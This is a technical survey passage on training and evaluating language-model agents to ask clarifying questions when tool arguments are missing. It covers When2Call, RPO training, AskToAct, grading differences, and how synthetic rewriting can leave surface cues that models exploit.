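|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "You would pay about $500 a month." | Never, because every request needs a tool |
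| Tool call | A call with 60 months filled in | The request gives every required value |
| Follow-up question | "Over how many months would you like to repay the loan?" | A required value is missing |
| Unable to answer | "I'm not able to calculate loan payments." | No available tool fits |

The test has 1,295 requests that require a tool call, 1,062 that require a question, and 1,295 that no available tool can answer. In the main evaluation, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four responses, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice, rather than having the model write its own response.

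### Pairs with a target margin

Ross and colleagues trained two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used SFT to train a baseline on existing tool-use data and a second version on the same data plus When2Call. The second version's training data had two examples that involve tool calls for each one that asks or declines, the ratio that gave the best overall results in their experiments.

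For the third version, they took the baseline approach and added reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which NVIDIA had used for its Nemotron-4 340B model. RPO is a variant of DPO. Both work on the margin m, which measures how far training has raised the better response relative to the worse one. DPO always rewards a larger margin, whereas RPO sets a target g based on how much better the first response is:

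g = η [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]

L = σ(g) log [σ(g) / σ(m)] + (1 − σ(g)) log [(1 − σ(g)) / (1 − σ(m))]

Here r is a reward score and η converts differences in reward into margins. The loss is zero when the margin m equals the target g. DPO pushes the margin up with a strength of 1 − σ(m), and RPO with a strength of σ(g) − σ(m). With a margin of 0.3 and a target of 1, the strength is 0.43 for DPO and 0.16 for RPO. Once the margin exceeds that target, RPO pushes it back down.

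In principle, this lets training reflect how serious a mistake is, which a plain preference pair does not record. A needless question about a car loan could get a small target, and a payment to an invented account number a large one. Ross and colleagues describe their pairs but not the rewards, so it is unclear how much their training used this. If every pair had the same target, RPO would amount to DPO with a fixed stopping point.

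Half of their pairs contrast the right response to a When2Call request with a randomly chosen wrong one. The other half contrast a correct tool call with a damaged copy, to protect the model's ability to make calls. The copy lacks a required argument, has a wrong value or, where the request needs several calls, omits one of them. For the car loan, the worse response might leave out the duration or put 48 months where the user said 60.

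### More questions, and more caution

These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Version | When2Call (F1) | Correct calls, Berkeley benchmark (%) | Correctly makes no call when no tool fits, Berkeley benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31.9 | 62.2 | 36.3 |
| SFT with When2Call | 49.4 | 57.5 | 61.0 |
| RPO with When2Call | 52.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |

SFT made the model too cautious, and its score fell by almost five points on requests that it should have answered with a tool call. We would expect this from the earlier argument about the SFT loss, since the target response in a third of the tool-use examples was a question or a refusal.

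Preference pairs can counteract the caution. When a request is complete, they contrast the call with a question or a refusal and make those responses less likely. The damaged calls keep half of the training focused on making calls well. The preference set also has 4,500 requests that need a call and 3,000 each for asking and declining, whereas the basic training set has equal numbers. Ross and colleagues don't test these changes separately, so the recovery could be due as much to the mix of requests as to the pairs. For the smaller model, RPO regained only 2.3 of the 6.2 points that SFT had lost.

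The counts on When2Call itself are less favourable to RPO. The percentages below are calculated from the published choices of the larger model:

| Version | Value missing: asks (%) | Value missing: calls anyway (%) | Request complete: calls (%) | Request complete: asks (%) | No tool fits: declines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.1 | 69.5 | 97.4 | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| SFT | 70.8 | 26.7 | 88.3 | 10.2 | 40.2 |
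| RPO | 64.1 | 24.4 | 76.6 | 11.4 | 65.6 |

SFT and RPO both cut the share of calls with a missing value from about 70% to about 25%. But SFT made the model better at distinguishing requests with missing values from complete ones. After RPO, the model asked less often than after SFT when a value was missing, and slightly more often when none was. RPO's higher F1 comes from declining requests that no tool can answer.

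RPO also made the model less likely to call a tool on complete When2Call requests, though its score for correct calls on the Berkeley benchmark recovered. The Berkeley score requires the right arguments as well as the right tool. Training on damaged calls may have made the model's arguments more accurate, which could offset the calls it no longer makes. When2Call's multiple-choice format could also exaggerate the drop in tool calls, because Mixtral generated both the training responses and the test options from the same prompts.

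Ross and colleagues found signs that the trained models favour phrasings from their training data, which might mean they respond to wording more than to meaning. They had the models write their own responses to 300 requests instead of choosing from fixed options, and GPT-4 Turbo sorted the responses into the four types. The baseline's F1 rose only from 31.9 to 34.8, while SFT's rose from 49.4 to 57.1 and RPO's from 52.4 to 66.1. The researchers conclude that fixed options can underestimate models trained on When2Call, and recommend using a judge to evaluate them.

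Some of this gap may come from how the F1 scores were averaged. The published choices give RPO an F1 of 52.4 only if direct answers, which are never correct, count as a fourth type with a score of zero. Averaged over the other three types, its F1 is 69.9, higher than the 66.1 from the judge. The judged scores apparently leave out the fourth type for at least some models, because GPT-4o's judged F1 equals its accuracy, 61.3, and couldn't be that high with a zero in the average. A preference for familiar phrasing is still plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

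The researchers also checked 50 examples of each type of synthetic text by hand. They reported a quality of 94% for the responses, and for the requests 92% in one place and 82% in another. Their table lists 3 faults in 150 responses and 9 in 100 requests, which would give 98% and 91%. They seem to have got 94% and 82% by dividing the total faults by 50, the number of examples of a single type.

All nine faulty requests were meant to be unanswerable with any of the tools. The 50 requests with a missing value had no faults, so the true fault rate for such requests is probably below about 6%. However, the checklist doesn't cover values that have an obvious default or that another tool could supply. The second omission matters because about three quarters of the test requests come with two or more tools.

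### Several missing values in one conversation

When2Call deletes one value, and its examples end with the agent's first response. *AskToAct* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains on the whole exchange. The researchers start with requests whose tool calls are known. They leave some intact and remove one argument, several arguments of one call, or arguments from several calls in the others. GPT-4 removes each value by omitting it or replacing it with a vaguer expression. The researchers discard a rewrite if the replacement is too similar to the original value, and keep the removed values as the correct answers.

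GPT-4 then writes a question for each missing value, in the order of the tool calls. A template supplies the user's reply, and the assistant confirms it before asking the next question. The conversation ends with the complete set of calls. In one example, the deleted values are "fried chicken" and "Lyft". A user ordering food surely cares about the dish, but someone who wants a ride may not mind which company provides it.

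Zhang and colleagues also teach the model to recover from bad questions. In 1,565 conversations, they insert a mistake, such as asking for information the user has already given, followed by a correction. Ordinary SFT would make the mistake more likely as well as the correction, so they leave the mistake's tokens out of the loss. The mistake stays in the context when the model is trained on the correction.

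They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and tested it with simulated users of six personality types. The unseen tools come from two collections that the model never trained on:

| Model | Missing values recovered, familiar tools (%) | Missing values recovered, unseen tools (%) | Correct arguments, familiar tools (F1) | Correct arguments, unseen tools (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 69.1 | 57.9 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
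| Llama 2 7B, AskToAct | 79.5 | 66.9 | 73.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted | 76.4 | 59.0 | 69.8 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 85.5 | 61.3 | 76.7 | 66.0 |

Without this training, Llama 2 recovered most of the missing values but almost never turned them into correct calls. Much of AskToAct's gain therefore comes from learning to write calls. Qwen2.5 7B, a newer model of similar size, came close to AskToAct on familiar tools without this training and did better on the arguments for unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues' claim that their model beats existing open models on unseen tools is true for their clarification measures but not for correct arguments.

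Training made the questions more efficient. On familiar tools, AskToAct's success rate per round of questions was 68.5%, compared with 49.9% for Qwen2.5 7B and 18.4% for the untrained Llama 2. It is less clear whether AskToAct also asks when nothing is missing, because only 8% of the requests in the collection used for training are complete, and none of the main measures tracks how often the model asks about complete requests.

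A smaller test on 100 requests comes closer to measuring over-asking:

| Training | Turns that ask for something already stated (%) | Imprecise questions (% of turns) | Irrelevant questions (% of turns) | Missing values never clarified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 22.3 | 16.5 | 36.7 |
| Ordinary conversations | 11.5 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 34.3 |
| Conversations with corrected mistakes | 9.0 | 15.3 | 11.5 | 26.8 |

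Training on ordinary conversations halved the needless questions but hardly changed how many missing values the model overlooked. Training on the corrected mistakes made it overlook fewer, but it also asked twice as many imprecise questions. Zhang and colleagues call this increase slight and attribute it to extra turns in which the model tries to correct itself. They acknowledge that they haven't explored values an agent must infer from earlier tool results, as in the cinema example.

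Crouse and colleagues at IBM add requests with missing values to longer conversations. Their method first has a model write a sequence of tool calls and then a user request that the calls would fulfil. Near the end, a model writes an overly general request that lacks a required value or a suitable tool, along with the assistant's clarifying question. The car loan request is one of these. The final training set has 5,000 examples, each made of up to ten conversations joined together. They report gains on three benchmarks for the whole method, so the results don't show how much the clarification step contributes.

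An earlier step in the same method could help with the labelling problem. The researchers check that a complete request contains what the calls need by having a model reconstruct the calls from the request alone, and they discard the example if the model doesn't recover every original value. Repeating this check after deleting a value would catch failed deletions. If a model can still fill in the deleted value correctly, the rest of the request probably implies it, or the value is such a common default that asking about it would add little.

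### Grading and counting invented arguments

Graders disagree about what an agent should do when a value is missing. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a framework that runs several agent benchmarks under the same conditions, uses a judge model to assess such cases. The judge is told to accept a question to the user, a reasonable default or a correct inference from context, and to fail an invented value, a wrong inference or a call that ignores the gap. Asking is therefore one of several good responses, which fits the cost rule better than a label that always requires a question. The drawback is that the judge has to decide, for example, whether a 60-month term for a car loan is a reasonable default or an invention.

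*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) grades agents only on how well they ask for missing parameters. It withholds parameters on purpose, sometimes by writing "my account" where the tool needs a specific account. A judge then scores the agent from 1 (made no attempt to identify the gap) to 5 (efficiently asked for everything missing). An agent that silently used a sensible default could pass under UniACE's instructions but get the lowest score here.

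Rates of invented arguments also vary with the setting. Of the older models tested on When2Call, Llama 3.1 70B chose a tool call for 95% of requests with a missing value, and Qwen 2.5 72B for 34%. *The Semantic Training Gap* reports a 2026 experiment with factory tools that accepted any text as an identifier, in which the model made up 43% of the identifiers across 72 calls. The agent could have looked up these identifiers, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents guess values that only the user knows.

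*System 1 agents* (2026) distinguishes inventing a missing value from misusing one given for something else. On underspecified requests, an agent called decider-4b never invented a value for a required parameter, but in five cases it used one written elsewhere in the text. In the car loan example, this would be like entering the 5.2 from the interest rate as the down payment. A check that looks only for values absent from the text would miss this error.

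These figures come from a few models and can't be assumed to hold for the strongest current agents. The software around a model can also affect its score. On the part of the Berkeley benchmark where no tool fits and the model shouldn't call one, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.7% in the original setup and 77.7% in UniACE's. UniACE accepts a final answer only through a dedicated tool, and a plain-text reply can trigger a message to try again. An agent that asks a clarifying question in plain text might get the same message and could then call a tool with an invented value.

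## How synthetic data can give the answer away

In When2Call's training data, Mixtral rewrote every request with a missing value, while the complete requests kept their original wording. A model trained on these requests could learn to compare each one with the tool's parameters. It could also learn to avoid calling the tool whenever a request is worded like Mixtral's rewrites. Both strategies fit the training data, and the second may be easier to learn.

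The same problem arises wherever researchers alter every ambiguous request and leave every clear one alone. Any trace of the alteration then becomes a surface cue, wording that predicts the label regardless of what the request means. Testing on data made by the same process doesn't expose this, because the test set contains the same cues. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, makes this point about the usual practice of training on 80% of a dataset and testing on the other 20%. The near-perfect scores on AmbigSQL may therefore come partly from recognizing how Gemini Ultra writes.

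### Traces of the rewriting

Deleting "ten" from the request for the ten customers who spent the most shortens it by one word, which is useless as a cue because requests vary in length by far more than that. Deleting a whole sentence, or several facts at once, makes short length a better predictor of ambiguity. Adding a conflicting statement makes a request longer, so a model trained on both kinds of alteration could learn to treat very short and very long requests as ambiguous.

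A broken sentence is a much stronger cue. In one of ClarifyCoder's examples, the docstring (the description at the top of a Python function) stops at the words "in the list that". A model could ask a good question, such as "Which elements of the list do you mean?", without understanding the function, because a description that ends in "that" is clearly unfinished. "Return the sum of the relevant numbers in the list" also leaves out which numbers to use, but it is grammatical, so a model that had only learned to spot broken sentences would guess instead of asking.

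Models used for rewriting also tend to reuse the same vague words. Two ambiguous database requests from the ACT experiments begin "Tell me about" and "Show me information about", while the clear version of the first is "How many singers do we have?" A model that asked for clarification whenever a request contained "about" would get all three right. When2Call bans phrases such as "a specific date", which guards against this kind of cue.

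The rewriting model's general style is harder to remove. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, checked for it while building a test for research agents. GPT-5.4 mini rewrote real users' clarified queries to leave out or obscure details, and GPT-4o then tried to tell each rewrite from the user's original vague query. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that the rewrites are reasonably similar to real queries. That seems fair, but with 486 rewrites, 58% is unlikely to be luck. GPT-4o was also only prompted for the task, while a model being fine-tuned is trained on thousands of labelled examples and could learn much fainter patterns.

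The cue can also be outside the request. Suppose researchers combine a new set of ambiguous requests with an existing set of clear ones, and only the new set comes with the instruction "Ask if anything is unclear". The model can then learn to ask a clarifying question whenever that instruction is present, even if the request is clear. If a developer left the instruction out, such a model would not ask even about ambiguous requests.

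If every target clarifying question has the same wording, the model never has to work out what is missing. APA's fixed replies, for example, fit any ambiguous question. Once the model has memorized such a reply, the reply's later tokens add almost nothing to the loss, so training no longer pushes the model to identify the missing information. In a multiple-choice test, a model may also choose an option because its phrasing is familiar, as may have happened with When2Call.

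### What happened in natural language inference

Researchers ran into the same problem years earlier in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a widely used dataset, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of these three relations. Given the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock," one worker wrote the contradiction "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

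In natural language inference, a model judges whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from a first, the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer. But workers writing hypotheses often made contradictions by adding "not", and sentences that neither follow nor contradict by adding a purpose, such as "to help provide for her family". Gururangan and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis. It beat chance, and they concluded that a model can do well on such datasets without doing any inference. Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on a range of datasets, because a correct decision should depend on both sentences.

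*HypoNLI* (2020) lists several remedies, all of which take more time and money: asking workers for more varied wording, filtering out examples that are easy for a classifier, and collecting data in several rounds. Its own experiments tested other remedies, which were removing some of the biased examples or training the model to ignore the bias. Researchers also built contrast sets, groups of nearly identical test examples with different correct labels. For example, the sentence about not taking money contradicts a premise about a woman selling sticks, but it could follow from one about a woman giving them away. A model that relies only on the word "not" gives the same label both times, so it must get one wrong.

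Replacing the crowd workers with language models didn't solve the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also did well on data written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on those written by people, which suggests that the models' hypotheses share patterns. For the crowd-written SNLI data, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as words that signal a contradiction. Its training method reduces their influence by giving less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model labels confidently. Leaving out this step lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points, but that score is a poor measure of the benefit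 because the same words predict the labels in SNLI's test set.

Question answering is a closer parallel to clarification, because the model also has to notice that a fact is missing. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, describe earlier automatically generated unanswerable questions as easy to identify. For SQuAD 2.0, they had crowd workers write more than 50,000 unanswerable questions designed to look like answerable ones. A strong system that scored 86% on the previous version, where every question had an answer, scored 66% on the new one. The crowd workers' questions still contain some cues, however. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that a classifier that sees only the question can identify SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

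### Telling the two explanations apart

Four tests can show whether a clarification model detects missing facts or detects the alteration:

| Test | If the model detects missing facts | If the model detects the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier on the surface cues alone | The model also does well on examples that the classifier gets wrong | The model fails on the same examples as the classifier |
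| Have the rewriting model reword clear requests without losing anything | The ask rate stays as low as for the originals | The ask rate rises towards the rate for ambiguous requests |
| Put the missing fact elsewhere in the conversation | The ask rate falls to the rate for clear requests | The ask rate stays high |
| Compare the model's question with the fact that was removed | The question asks for that fact | The question is generic or asks about something else |

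One way to check for shortcuts is to train a classifier to predict which instructions need clarification from surface cues alone, such as the number of words, whether the last sentence is complete and how many vague terms appear. If the classifier does no better than guessing, those cues can't explain the fine-tuned model's success, though other cues still could. If it does well, the dataset has a shortcut, but the model may not have used it. Comparing the model's scores on the examples the classifier gets right (the easy ones) and wrong (the hard ones) helps show whether it did. A model that copied the classifier would score 100% on the easy examples and zero on the hard ones. *HypoNLI* uses the gap between such easy and hard subsets to measure bias.

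Tool use allows a test even closer to the one in natural language inference. Whether a car-loan request is complete depends on both the request and the tool's parameters, so researchers can hide the parameters and have a classifier predict completeness from the request alone. Above-chance accuracy could be a sign that the wording of the synthetic requests gives the answer away, although the classifier could also have learned that loans usually have a term and that a request without one is probably incomplete.

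The remedy for the training data is to match ambiguous and clear requests on the features the classifier relies on, or to give less weight to the examples it finds easy.

The rewriting model can also produce a clear version of the customer request, such as "Using orders.csv, identify the ten customers with the highest spending in March and write their names to top_customers.csv." This version has the rewriting model's style but no missing information, so if the fine-tuned model asks a question about it, that suggests it is reacting to the style. In *RATE* (2024), a method for finding out what reward models respond to, a language model changes one property of a text, such as its sentiment, and then changes it back. The equivalent here would be to have the rewriting model delete "ten" and then put it back, so that both the ambiguous and clear versions have been through the rewriter.

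This control can go wrong. The language model in the RATE experiments often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, until the researchers explicitly told it not to. Many user requests are questions, so rewriting them would need the same instruction. Some double rewrites also contained odd phrases, such as "frustratingly square" where the original question about folding clothes had "perfectly square". A person should also check that the rewrite has kept everything it should, as Wen and colleagues did for their vague queries. They checked that each rewrite hid the intended information and preserved the rest, and revised 6% of the rewrites to make them more natural and another 8% to obscure technical terms properly.

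Researchers can fix the training data by adding rewrites that leave the instruction unambiguous, with an ordinary answer as the target. The rewriter's style then no longer predicts whether the target is a clarifying question.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in whether the needed fact is present. The question pairs that Kuhn and colleagues made for CLAM come close, but their wording also differs, so a model could do well by flagging every question that contains "she" as ambiguous. Putting the fact in an earlier message avoids this because the question itself stays the same. For example, "Where in England was she born?" is clear if the user has just mentioned Judi Dench.

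Here is an example with invented numbers. Researchers take 200 requests like the one for the ten customers and make four versions of each. They keep or delete the number in the request, and precede the request with a message that either gives the number or is about something else. The trained model's ask rates are:

| Request | Earlier message gives the number (%) | Earlier message is about something else (%) |
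|---|---|---|
| With the number | 5 | 6 |
| Without the number | 45 | 78 |

An ordinary test would include only the right-hand column, where the model appears to do very well. It asks for clarification on 78% of the requests that lack a number and 6% of those that have one, a gap of 72 points. But when the user has already given the number, the model still asks for clarification on 45% of the altered requests. Supplying the number removes only 33 of the 72 points. The other 39, more than half of the model's apparent skill, are a reaction to the altered wording.

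The model may also have overlooked the earlier message. The researchers can check by asking it directly how many customers the user wants. If it answers "ten" but still requests clarification in the original setting, poor reading isn't the explanation.

The unrelated message matters because extra text alone can change the ask rate. Su and Cardie found that models rarely ask for clarification, and do so even less when a question comes with a context passage. Without the unrelated message, a fall in the ask rate might be due only to the extra text.

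Training on all four versions from this test can fix the problem. The target for the same altered request is then a question half of the time and an answer the other half. By the earlier argument about the SFT loss, a model that uses only the request minimizes its loss by asking with 50% probability, which gives an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on that choice. It can get a lower loss only by using the rest of the conversation.

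Researchers who delete a fact from an instruction can check whether the model's question asks for that fact. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gives an example with building blocks. One instruction calls for a stack of four green blocks and continues "Stack blue blocks to the right of the green ones", without saying how many blue blocks to use. Gemini, GPT and Claude models asked 168 questions, all about the missing colour or number except for four about position, which came up when the structure was difficult. These models had no special training on altered requests, so they had no chance to learn the habits of whoever altered them. However, the instructions only ever lacked a colour or a number, which made the right question easier to find than in ordinary use.

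This test catches stock questions, such as the "Could you provide more context?" that Li and colleagues describe, but not a model that reads a request cut off at "in the list that" and asks what comes next, because that question names the missing fact. To keep stock questions out of the training data, developers can vary the wording of the target questions and discard any that would fit most other requests equally well. A simple way to find those is to shuffle the questions and see whether a judge can match them to their requests.

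### Why a lower score on new data is hard to interpret

*When Benchmarks Mislead* also recommends testing on a separate dataset. For clarification, this could mean requests altered by a different language model from the one that altered the training requests. A lower score on these would suggest that the trained model had learned patterns in the first model's rewriting. If the score stayed the same, that would be only weak evidence against this, since language models seem to share many of those patterns. Mixing several rewriters in the training data helps keep the trained model from relying on patterns particular to one of them, but not on patterns they share.

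A lower score on another dataset can have other causes too. In *Discourse Comprehension* (2021), researchers trained a model to recognize when an article doesn't answer a question. They cut every training article to its first 12 sentences and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer came later. The model was right on 84% of questions made this way and 67% of questions from another dataset. About 59% of the questions in each set were answerable, so the model's lead over always saying "answerable" shrank from 25 points to 8. But the researchers had shortened the articles for both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a short article couldn't have given the label away. The other dataset's questions may have been harder or different in kind.

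### Some cues are part of a real gap

Surface cues can also occur in data that isn't synthetic. The question-only classifier in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* also worked on Natural Questions, a set of people's search engine queries that nobody had altered to make them unanswerable. It predicted whether a query was answerable with 72.7% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for always giving the most common label.

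The researchers looked at 50 queries that both this classifier and a full question-answering model had judged correctly. Of these, 32% were obviously too vague or not valid questions, such as "history of 1st world war in Bangla language". Another 13% contained telltale words, as in "which of the following would result in an snp?" The words "which of the following" are a surface cue, but they also make the query unanswerable, because the list of options is missing. The classifier was wrong about 8.5% of ill-defined queries, compared with 33.9% of factual questions whose answers weren't in the document.

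A clarification model should react to cues such as a missing noun or an absent list, and filtering out every example that contains one would teach it to ignore them. Filtering would also favour deletions that leave no trace but create a new task, such as removing "in March". Only cues unrelated to the missing fact should be removed, such as synonyms the rewriter overuses. One way to separate the two kinds is to train the cue classifier on synthesized requests and then apply it to real ones. Cues that still predict which requests are incomplete are worth keeping.

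Pairs with the missing fact restored elsewhere also help, because nobody has to decide which cues are legitimate. The model can still use a gap in the sentence as a reason to look for the fact, but it learns to ask only if the fact isn't given elsewhere.

People's revisions of their own queries are another source of training data without the wording patterns that a rewriter introduces. Wen and colleagues collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers who used a research agent for two weeks. In 176 pairs, the final query contained information that the first one lacked, most often a limit on scope, such as a time period or place. In these pairs, the first query is a naturally underspecified request, and the final one shows what to ask about. Final queries are probably longer on average, so a model could still use length as a cue. Three people also can't supply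 thousands of examples.

### The closest thing to a direct test

Searches of the research literature up to October 2026 found no paper that tests clarification-trained models for these cues. The searches didn't cover related work on training models to abstain or on maths problems with missing premises, which may include such a test.

*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) comes closest, but it tested older models that had no clarification training. Its dataset, DUST, pairs 2,123 underspecified sentences with more specific ones, such as "Don't spend too much" with "Don't spend too much cash". Each prompt contained both sentences and labeled one as underspecified and the other as more specified. The researchers checked whether the model gave the correct labels a higher probability than the swapped ones. Mistral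 7B did so 74% of the time, Llama 2 7B 65% and GPT-2 XL 53%, where chance is 50%.

Wildenburg and colleagues removed one cue by excluding sentences that scored poorly on an automatic measure of grammar, but sentence length remains a cue. About three quarters of the pairs come from edits to wikiHow articles that added information, so the more specific sentence is nearly always the longer one. A rule that picked the longer sentence as the more specific one would therefore score about as well overall as Mistral, even if it got all the other pairs wrong. All of the models did badly on sentences with an unclear pronoun, most of which come from a well-known test set. Wildenburg and colleagues suspect that the models had seen those sentences in training. Reliance on length could also explain the result, because the two sentences in such a pair differ mainly in the gender or number of a noun and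 so are about the same length.

The researchers did check for surface cues, with a regression on sentence length, word length, word frequency, concreteness and the age at which people typically learn the words. They found a significant effect only for concreteness, which they consider reasonable because people also associate concrete words with specificity. However, the regression used results from a second experiment, which measured whether models preferred the right continuation of the more specific sentence, so it can't show whether length explains the 74%. The figures for length are also inconsistent, with a p-value of 0.21 but a confidence interval that excludes zero (−0.28 to −0.03). Both are averages over several models, so length may have mattered for some of them.

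The weaker models came much closer to Mistral than usual on sentences such as "Andrei and Danny held the yellow bag and chair", where "yellow" may or may not describe the chair. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that these sentences are hard to parse, and that models may treat this difficulty as a sign of underspecification. A clarification model that did the same would ask about complicated requests that are clear and answer simple ones that lack necessary information.

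## Evidence on whether trained models detect real ambiguity

"Detecting ambiguity" can mean that a model's internal state differs between ambiguous and clear requests, that the model can tell the two apart when asked, or that it asks the user a question without being told to look for ambiguity. A model can have one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Models call questions ambiguous but rarely ask about them

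Su and Cardie tested whether models recognize ambiguous questions and whether they ask for clarification, using the same 1,000 AmbigQA questions for both. Annotators had labelled 575 of the questions ambiguous and 425 clear. Ten general-purpose models first answered the questions, and GPT-5 nano checked each response for a clarifying question. In a separate run, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. The fourth column is the average of the two before it, and guessing would give 50%.

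| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous (%) | Clear questions judged clear (%) | Average (%) | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 48.2 | 62 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 38.1 | 59 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 94.1 | 55 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 39.5 | 52 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 58.6 | 60 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 50.8 | 56 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
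| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 69.6 | 62 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 38.4 | 54 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 31.8 | 51 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 36.7 | 52 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Su and Cardie describe this pattern as "knowing but not showing". The "not showing" part is well supported, but the models have only a limited ability to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Most of them recognize a majority of the ambiguous questions, but they also call many of the clear ones ambiguous. The prompt may encourage this by describing an ambiguous question as one that could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts, which is true of almost any short question.

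If GPT-4.1 asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would seek clarification on 76% of the ambiguous questions and 52% of the clear ones. At those rates, if only 16% of requests were ambiguous, as in PACIFIC's development split, 78% of its clarifying questions would be unneeded, only slightly below the 84% for a model that always asked.

The models also explain ambiguity differently from people. Su and Cardie had GPT-5 sort the models' explanations by type, counting only questions that the model had correctly recognized as ambiguous. Nearly all the models attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several people or things more often than humans did. They less often mentioned scope, such as whether "where did the fighting happen" asks for a continent or a battlefield. The models may therefore have correctly judged some questions ambiguous for a different reason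 than the one the annotators had in mind.

When the models simply answered, none asked for clarification more than 5.4% of the time. Claude Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Claude Sonnet was more selective, but its 2.3% clarification rate amounts to 13 questions. The judge's labels are also too unreliable for small differences to mean much. In GPT-4.1's responses to clear questions, the judge found an answer in 99.5% and no refusals or clarifying questions, but it labeled only 93.4% as answers without a refusal or clarifying question. By the judge's definitions, the two percentages should be equal.

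A low ask rate isn't necessarily a fault on this test. A wrong answer to a trivia question does little harm, and a response that covers two readings counts as an answer. Many users would also have received a wrong answer even after clarifying what they meant, because GPT-4.1 correctly answered every annotated reading for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions.

These models are at least a year old. It is also unclear which Claude models were tested, because the text lists Claude 3.5 but an appendix table lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Newer models can ask many questions when their instructions invite them, as GPT-5.2 did in LHAW, but that doesn't show what they do without such instructions.

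Training a model to reason before it answers may not solve the problem either. Su and Cardie cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues that includes underspecified questions and is subtitled "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions". Su and Cardie's own experiment doesn't compare a model before and after reasoning training, so it can't isolate the effect.

### Retrieved passages change the judgement

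Su and Cardie repeated both runs with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. With the passages, GPT-4o became more inclined to call questions clear. It correctly judged 64.2% of clear questions, up from 38.1%, but 62.4% of ambiguous ones, down from 80.3%. A model that used the passages well would have found more readings of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that the presence of passages acts as a cue that the question is answerable.

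The published figures only partly support this. Six of the ten models recognized fewer ambiguous questions with the passages, and the other four recognized more. The average of the two classes rose for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the passages seem to have given most models some useful information.

The results on the annotators' rewrites are harder to explain by the presence of passages alone. AmbigQA includes 2,460 rewrites of the ambiguous questions in the sample, each worded to allow only one reading. If passages made any question look answerable, models should have judged the rewrites clear more often with passages than without. Seven of the ten models did so less often, and Qwen2.5 7B's rate fell from 54.1% to 31.2%. The passages were retrieved for the original question, so they may mention several readings, and a model could react to that variety even though the rewrite specifies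 which one the user means. This would still be a superficial use of the passages, but different from reacting to their presence.

The passages also reduced how often Claude Haiku asked for clarification, from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear ones. It therefore became more selective, though after the drop it asked on only about 14 ambiguous questions and 2 clear ones.

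### What a probe can read inside a model

A model might register ambiguity internally even if it never mentions it. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers that a language model computes while it reads a request. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of such numbers, called activations. A typical probe averages these lists over all tokens to get a single list z, then estimates the probability that the request is ambiguous as

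σ(w · z + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, as in the DPO loss. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the language model.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones using the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They trained on 400 questions of each kind and tested on 1,000 of each. Accuracy was 91% to 95% on AmbigQA and 94% to 97% on SituatedQA. They then identified the individual activation values, which they call neurons, that the probe relied on most. A new probe using only one neuron from Mistral or Gemma, or three from Llama, was nearly as accurate and also worked on the dataset it wasn't trained on.

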